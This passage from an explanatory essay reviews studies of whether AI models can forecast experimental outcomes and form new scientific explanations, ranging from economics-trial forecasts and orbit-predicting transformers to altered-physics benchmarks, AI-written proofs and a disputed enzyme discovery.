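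Luo and colleagues checked for two less interesting explanations of the models' success. When the researchers showed the models only the altered sentences, they did much worse, so they must have used the background and methods too, not just awkward wording left by the rewriting. The models also did no better on papers from January 2023 than on those from October, though they should have done better if they had trained on early drafts. A small model that the group trained from scratch, without the test papers or any preprints, also beat the experts.

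These experiments were probably similar to earlier work. An abstract usually begins with what is known and why the researchers ran the study, so guessing that the results will fit that background should often be correct. Choosing between two versions of an abstract is also much easier than predicting a result unaided. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends more on many noisy signals from different subfields than on deduction, and they expect people to continue providing the explanations. They add that a result a model predicts with high confidence might be only an incremental advance. Elton would describe what these models learned as a very large collection of rules of thumb.

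### Forecasting economic trials

Vivalt's test is harder because the models had to predict the size of each effect. Sizes are measured in standard deviations, which show how much people typically differ. If pupils' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, a tutoring programme that raises the average by 3 points has an effect of 0.2.

The table gives the average squared error for 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Because most effects in economics are small, always predicting "no effect" gives a fairly low error.

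| Forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicts no effect | 0.0400 |
| Predicts the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error is about half the lazy forecaster's. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, since the same trial with different participants would give a slightly different result. After subtracting the error due to chance, Vivalt puts Astra's error at 0.0145 and the lazy forecaster's at 0.0383. Astra's median miss was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than one point on the pupils' test.

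The models also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Results were further from the forecast when the range was wide, so the ranges helped show which trials were hard to predict. The models overstated effects less than GPT-4 had in the survey experiments. When Vivalt fitted a line through forecasts and results, the slope for Astra was 0.86, where 1 would mean that forecasts and results rose by the same amount.

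Vivalt didn't measure how new each trial was, but offers a comparison with closely related trials. In an earlier collection of trials from developing countries, predicting each result by averaging the other trials of the same treatment and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, gave a median error of 0.093. This is larger than Astra's error, but the effects in the two collections differ in size, so the errors aren't directly comparable. The result still suggests that close precedents aren't enough for a good forecast, because the same treatment can work differently in different places.

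Most of the trials were probably not very surprising. Vivalt describes the result as a sobering comment on economics, and asks what researchers gain from trials that only modestly change what people already expected. The sample may also favour predictable trials. Of the 14,103 possible questions Vivalt's procedure produced, only 1,459 had a clear plan, a matching result and usable units. Forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer.

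### Physics, chemistry and biology

Scores are much lower in the natural sciences. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments that other researchers had published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and asks for the outcome. About 40% offer three or four options, and the rest ask for a number or a written answer. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14% and 26% without web access. Experts in the matching subfields scored about 20%.

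The best models beat the experts, but neither did well. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score

0.40 × 1/4 = 10% to 0.40 × 1/3 ≈ 13%

so the weakest models were barely ahead of guessing.

*SciPredict* also provides some of the best evidence on whether predictions become less accurate further from what is known. The experts rated each question from 1 (impossible to predict without running the experiment) to 5 (should be predictable by reasoning). They correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated 1 and about 80% of those they rated 5. The models also did better on questions the experts rated more predictable, but the models' own ratings had almost no relation to whether their answers were right.

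Confidence tracked accuracy in Vivalt's and Luo's tests, but not in Sehwag's. Part of the difference may come from how confidence was measured. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities a model gave to text, while Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their own certainty from 1 to 5. But Vivalt also asked models to judge their confidence, and their answers were useful. Other possible reasons are that Vivalt's models were mostly newer and that economists' trials may be more alike than experiments from 33 subfields of natural science.

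The models often lacked relevant knowledge or failed to apply it. Giving them background facts chosen by specialists raised their scores by about three points on average. The facts helped even when the models already had some of that knowledge. Most models did worse when they first had to generate their own background facts than when they had none.

A study of gene activity shows how a model can score well without predicting what a particular intervention does. Biologists disturb a cell, such as by switching off one gene, and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance and others to hardly any. *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations* (2026) tested a rule that predicts each gene's most common response whatever the disturbance. On disturbances absent from the training data, the rule scored 0.88 out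 of 1 at identifying which genes would respond, higher than every language model tested. When the researchers scored each gene separately, so that its usual response no longer helped, language models that reasoned about mechanisms did little better than chance.

A forecaster who knows only the usual responses is like Elton's person with the list of remedies. Without the comparison to the simple rule, a language model's good overall score here might have looked like evidence that it understood the mechanisms.

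### Machine-learning experiments

Experiments on AI systems can test resemblance more directly, because researchers can run many of them and record exactly what they changed. In 2025 the results were mixed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had models read about two competing research ideas and pick the one that worked better. In each of 1,585 pairs, at least one idea came from a paper published after their cut-off of 1 June 2024. GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and the researchers concluded that unaided models did no better than random guessing.

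However, they asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and a model scored only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, so GPT-4.1's sensitivity to the order may have hidden some skill.

After further training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. On 45 pairs from language research it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. Wen and colleagues also tested it on unpublished projects, which had never been on the internet, and it scored 63.6%. That score would fit 21 correct answers out of 33, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve. The score could be lower on unpublished projects even if the model recalled no published results, because a paper's new method usually beats its rivals, while unpublished ideas can more easily fail.

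Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, compared a language model with a program that predicts a change's effect by averaging the results of the most similar recorded changes. They used records of 2,653 real experiments, such as changes to a model's design or training recipe. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 5 records from four training set-ups and asked it to predict the effects of 71 changes in a fifth. They removed those 71 changes and any near-duplicates from the records.

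The table shows how well each method ranked the changes from best to worst, where 1 is the correct order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order.

| Training set-up | Opus 5, no records | Lookup of similar changes | Opus 5, records from the other set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
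| Nanochat | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

Opus 5 beat the lookup in every set-up, even without the records. In one example, which the researchers selected, the change to Nanochat involved a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The lookup predicted an improvement of 0.018 because similar changes had mostly helped in the other set-ups. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would get worse by 0.035. Opus 5 also did better on average, which is hard to explain if it only matched each change to similar ones.

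Even so, Opus 5 predicted better with records from the same set-up. On OLMo3-100M, it scored 0.90 with those records and 0.83 with records from the other set-ups, although the two tests used different sets of changes. All the set-ups were also small language models of a kind that researchers often write about, so Opus 5 could draw on a large literature about what each change usually does.

Models have improved slowly at predicting exact scores. *TasteVal* (2026) has models predict the score of a machine-learning experiment from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Using the best score so far as the prediction gives an error of 0.561 on *TasteVal*'s scale. The models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023.

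Someone who predicts from resemblance can also have a theory. *Science Prediction Universe* mentions Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict the density and atomic weight of gallium years before anyone isolated it. He arrived at such figures largely by comparing the missing element with its neighbours in the table. Unlike the lookup program, he had a good account of which elements were alike in the ways that mattered.

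### Events without precedent

Models have also become much better at forecasting world events. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared models with experts on questions from two quarters of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Lu judged that the best models might match the site's average user but didn't match the experts. According to a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, cited by Vivalt, models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

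We can learn little from this about Elton's question on trade with France. Most forecasting questions are about familiar kinds of events, such as whether a candidate will win an election, so forecasters can start from how often similar events have happened before. They can also make predictions without knowing what causes what. For example, they can predict ice-cream sales from how many people are wearing shorts, even though the shorts don't affect sales.

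Testers can check a prediction about something that has never happened only after somebody does it. Two papers in Vivalt's sample, on bans on phones in schools and on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, come close to this case. Both policies were fairly new in the United States, but schools elsewhere had already banned phones, and economists had studied taxes on sugary drinks for years. These two papers and one other from the same registry supplied only 53 of the 1,459 questions, too few to show whether forecasts get worse for untried policies.

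If the United States ended trade with France, researchers could check a model's forecast against only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell skill from luck. A better test would use dozens of new policies, record the model's forecasts before each policy began, and have economists rate how closely each policy resembled anything governments had tried before.

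## Can models form explanations that nobody gave them?

In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity and the irregular orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit was also slightly irregular, and in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter as the cause, this time near the Sun. Nobody found any. The irregularity came from an error in Newton's law, and Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for it in 1915.

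Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position by applying Newton's existing theory of gravity, but explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory. A model that forecasts the result of an economic trial may be doing what Le Verrier did with Neptune, applying theories it learned from other people's writing. Deutsch could accept that every such forecast is correct and still hold that fitting a model to data can't produce a new theory.

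### Orbits without gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and decades later Newton explained them with a law of force that also covers falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

Their model was a transformer, the type of network inside language models, with 109 million parameters, and it was trained on planets' positions instead of text. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded every planet's position at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 steps and gave each step its own token, so the model could train by predicting the next token, as GPT-2 did. In solar systems outside its training data, its average squared error for the next position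 was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

The researchers then trained the model further on some of the true forces on the planets and had it fill in the rest. Under Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet with masses m1 and m2 at distance r is proportional to

m1 × m2 ÷ r²

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so nobody could work out the size of the force from the orbit alone. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test system in the extra training. Anyone who knows the law of gravity can then easily work out the others. If the force is 4 units when the planet is 10 AU from the star (an AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), it is 1 unit at 20 AU.

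The model predicted forces poorly. To find out what law its predictions followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on the predicted forces for five random samples of solar systems, each of which they call a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the model's forces |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m1 × m2 ÷ r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1 ÷ r + m2) |
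| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m1)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1 ÷ m1) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance at all. Each is also the cosine of a number between −1 and 1, so it always lies between 0.54 and 1, and the forces it gives never differ by as much as a factor of two. The simulated orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 AU, and that alone should make the forces differ by up to

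(42 ÷ 0.3)² = 19,600

These formulas summarise the model's output, and the network may compute nothing like them. A program that must fit a short formula to muddled numbers will return a strange one, and probably a different one each time. The search did work on better estimates. When the researchers gave a simple program the true masses and distances and had it estimate each force from the two most similar known cases, the search recovered Newton's law in all five galaxies. The simple program had a large advantage, though, because the researchers had already chosen the quantities that matter.

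A model can predict orbits accurately without using forces, because it can find the ellipse that fits the path so far and continue along it. In Elton's terms, the ellipse and the law of force belong to the same Rashomon set for this task. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar with the board game Othello. When a network reconstructed the board wrongly, the wrong board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, and the network's training had required only legal moves.

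Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that changes to the training could push a transformer towards the law of force. The 7,000 position tokens start out as unrelated symbols, and the original model had learned only roughly which of them lie close together, which makes it hard to calculate a distance. So they gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training paths to stop small errors from building up. They also limited how far back the model could look. Over a short time step, Newton's laws need only the last two positions:

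next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions aren't enough to determine the shape of an ellipse. Liu and colleagues report that a model given a long history of positions fitted ellipses, while one given a short history came to represent forces. Training on positions alone can therefore lead to something like Newton's law, but the researchers already knew that law and chose the short history because of it.

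Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet, with the true size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the others. The prompt mentioned a planet and its sun but didn't reveal that the numbers were forces. In the printed example, the number is 2.908 × 10^-5 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Someone who suspects an inverse-square law can multiply it by the squared distance:

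2.908 × 10^-5 × (26.06² + 7.01²) ≈ 0.0212

Dividing by the squared distance at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), then gives the missing number there:

0.0212 ÷ (20.28² + 15.66²) ≈ 3.23 × 10^-5

Most of the models' predictions were poor, and the formulas that fitted them, though simpler than those in the table, confirmed this.

The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *Harvard and MIT Study* took these results as evidence that AI models are not ready to make scientific discoveries. It also says that the three language models predicted the paths accurately, but the researchers had given them the paths. These models had surely seen Newton's law many times in training, so they failed to recognise where a known theory applied. The orbit model is a better test of whether a model can form a new theory, but it was trained only on positions and, as The Algorithmic Bridge points out, was about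 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a large model learns from text, which includes people's explanations.

### Finding a law that somebody has changed

Researchers can test a language model's ability to make discoveries by changing a law of nature in a simulation and letting the model experiment. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 laws of physics, from gravity to radioactive decay, in nine ways each. It builds each altered law into three set-ups, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest set-up, the model chooses the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and gets back the output, such as the force between them.

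Suppose the force is 8 units at one metre and 1 unit at two metres. Newton's law would give 2 units at two metres, so something else is going on. The force might fall with the cube of the distance, or it might shrink eightfold with every extra metre. Both fit so far, and a measurement at four metres separates them:

Cube of the distance: 8 ÷ 4³ = 0.125

Eightfold per metre: 8 ÷ 8³ ≈ 0.016

In the hardest set-up, the model might see only how objects move and have to work out the force from that. An answer counts as right if the formula has the correct form, whatever its constants. The table gives some of the scores for models that had no tool for running code.

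| Model | Simplest set-up, smallest changes | Hardest set-up, largest changes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 29.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 13.9% | 65.0% |
| o4-mini | 91.0% | 2.8% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 3.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.2% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.1% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The bottom two models answer without reasoning at length first, and the others are reasoning models. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so the gap between R1 and V3 arose after the text training.

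Nobody had written these altered laws down, so GPT-5 found them without being able to recall them. Whether the laws count as explanations depends on the standard. On Woodward's account, a formula that gives the force for any masses and distance answers what-if questions and so explains something. Deutsch would want to know why the force behaves that way. The models also didn't have to work out which quantities to vary, and the answer was always a variation on a familiar law.

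Knowing a law can make it harder for a model to find an altered version of it. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same task with real laws and with altered versions of them. Twenty of the laws were classics, and 24 came from papers published after the models' cut-off dates. Given four measurements that the researchers had chosen, the models found the exact real law in 58.6% of runs for the classics and 21.3% for the recent laws. They found the altered law in none of the runs for the classics and in 8.9% for the recent laws.

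Part of the drop occurs because four measurements are enough to confirm a law one already suspects but may not be enough to find a strange one. This doesn't explain why altered classic laws were harder than altered recent ones, unless the alterations to the classic laws were harder. When GPT-6 Astra chose its own experiments, it did only slightly better with the altered classic laws, succeeding in 1.7% of runs.

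Models also make mistakes in handling their own evidence. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on *NewtonBench*. In 25.1% of runs, its claims didn't match its own data, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. The researchers then added a program that keeps a list of hypotheses, marks which observations support or contradict each one, and has the model compare four candidates whenever it proposes a new one. The second error fell to 9.5% of runs, and the model's score on the tasks rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. Since the model hadn't changed, part of its weakness lay in how it organised its guesses and criticism.

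### Worlds with hidden parts

Changing an exponent in a theory doesn't change the kinds of things the theory contains. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a larger change, in which Einstein replaced the idea of a force with curved space-time. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to this kind of change in *DiscoverPhysics*, using 22 simulated worlds, some of which contain invisible particles, an extra dimension, or forces that change with time. The model places test particles, sees noisy records of their paths, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new paths. It passes if the program's error is small and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by people.

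Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. If every world had been equally hard for it, five attempts would have been enough to pass

1 − 0.736^5 ≈ 78%

of them. It therefore passed some worlds fairly reliably and never passed half of them. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden parts.

Wiemann and colleagues emphasise that a model can predict well without explaining equally well. GPT-5.5 predicted paths with the smallest error, while Claude Opus 4.7 got the best average mark for its explanations. However, Claude's mark was 0.61 and GPT-5.5's was 0.59, each with an uncertainty of 0.03, so the difference shows almost nothing. Varying the number of rounds of experiments gives better evidence. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not, so it seems to have settled on an idea early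 and then adjusted the numbers. Deutsch calls a theory that survives through such adjustments "easy to vary".

Scientists also have to notice that something needs explaining. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting models explore a simulated room of balls and boxes, with no task and no hint that anything was odd. Each of the room's fourteen versions had one altered law. A run counted as a discovery only if the final report stated the law correctly, with its conditions, and the model's own experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of runs (consistent with 7 out of 42), and the other eleven models never did. Claude Opus 5 also stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports met the evidence requirement.

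In one room, a force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw pauses the force for ten counts. While GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball for a collision test, the red ball started to move by itself. The model postponed the test, measured the delay, and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. In another room, a red and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided. This could happen because the balls exchange colours or because each one flips between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which should stay red if they exchange colours and turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

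This is conjecture and refutation in Popper's sense, and nobody had told the model what to conjecture about. But the result comes from one model, which succeeded in one run out of six, on laws that can be stated in a few words. GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate rose to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue for each room.

### Models that stop at an earlier year

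A model trained only on old books can't have read about later discoveries, so it could try to make them itself. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several such models. TypewriterLM has 7 billion parameters and training text that stops at 1913, GPT-1900 has 3 billion parameters, and Talkie-1930 has 13 billion. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for classical Chinese.

A model trained only on text up to 1913 could attempt the problem that Le Verrier failed to solve. Astronomers had long known by then that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's law predicts, and Einstein had published the special theory of relativity in 1905. A tester could ask the model for a theory of gravity that accounts for the difference.

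*A Language Model from 1913* measures how well each model predicts text from after its cut-off. TypewriterLM averages 1.24 bits per byte (roughly a letter) on text from before 1913 and 1.60 on later text, an increase of 30%. For Talkie-1930 the increase is 41%. But unfamiliar slang or an unfamiliar war would raise these figures just as an unfamiliar theory would, so they don't measure a model's ability to make discoveries.

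If a model trained only on text up to 1913 failed to explain Mercury's orbit, that would prove little, because the largest of these models is less than a tenth the size of GPT-3 and hardly any physicist of the time could have explained it either. A success would be strong evidence against Deutsch's view, provided that no later text had entered the training data through a misdated scan or a modern preface.

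### Is a proof an explanation?

In mathematics, AI systems have already gone beyond what people knew. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

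The theorem compares two ways of combining a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below them,

determinant = a × d − b × c

permanent = a × d + b × c

For a table with 20 rows, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent both add up about 2.4 × 10^18 products, and the determinant has minus signs in front of half of them. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can compute it with about 2,700 multiplications by turning entries into zeros. This trick doesn't work for the permanent. VP ≠ VNP means that, whatever the method, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

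A proof shows that a statement is true but not always why. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether every step is correct but not whether the proof is illuminating. Still, any correct proof of this theorem contains the answer to at least one what-if question. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. The proof must therefore rely somewhere on a property of ordinary numbers that this arithmetic lacks, and a reader who finds that step learns part of why the permanent is hard.

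Mathematicians had known the question for over forty years without finding an argument that settled it, so the systems that wrote these proofs did more than apply a known theory to a new case. But people had posed the question, and people also supplied the theory behind a result that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano proved one case of the conjecture, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

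The conjecture concerns class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every whole number factors into primes in only one way. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed that a group appears less often the more symmetries it has. Their rule predicts, for instance, that about 44% of the class groups in one well-studied family have a size divisible by three, and it explained patterns that mathematicians had seen in tables but not understood. It was a guess at an explanation, of the kind Deutsch has in mind, and forty years later the agents helped to show that part of it is right.

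### An enzyme that another team had found

In science, it can be hard to tell whether a model discovered something. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

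The agents could have reached the finding in at least three ways:

- Recall: the team's conversations with Claude entered its training data. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts.
- Guidance: people who knew where to look steered the search. Mestre thought it likelier that people had guided the agents more than Anthropic suggested, and did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic also told the newspaper that its biology team cannot access user transcripts.
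- Independent discovery: the agents found the system for themselves. The Copenhagen team had already found it, so a thorough search of similar data could well turn it up again.

The finding looks the same in all three cases, so comparing it with the earlier work can't show which one occurred. The agents' instructions and the order of their searches would be better evidence. For example, if the agents had examined thousands of enzyme families before reaching this one, recall and guidance would both be less likely.

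Even an independent discovery would not yet be an explanation, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does. The agents had noticed that it resembles CRISPR, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does a similar job in the cell.

### Tasks with and without a checker

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is about as verifiable as a task can be. Finding the function of the enzyme system is more open-ended, because nobody has a list of possible answers and each test takes laboratory work.

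Their contrast fits the difference between the two results, but it fits the simulated worlds less neatly. Each world has a definite law, and a model can test any guess with another experiment. Yet GPT-6 Astra missed the law in most rooms, even with a clue. It usually stopped after about 40 of its 100 turns, sometimes with questions unresolved, and a limit of 500 turns made no difference. A model can use Lean to check whether a proof is finished, but in the rooms it had to decide which guesses to test and when it had tested them enough.

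Explanations are also harder than proofs to use in reinforcement learning, because no program can measure whether an explanation is hard to vary. For *DiscoverPhysics*, people had to write a rubric for each world before a second model could grade the explanations, which is one reason it has only 22 worlds. *NewtonBench* has 324 tasks, and grading them only requires comparing one formula with another.
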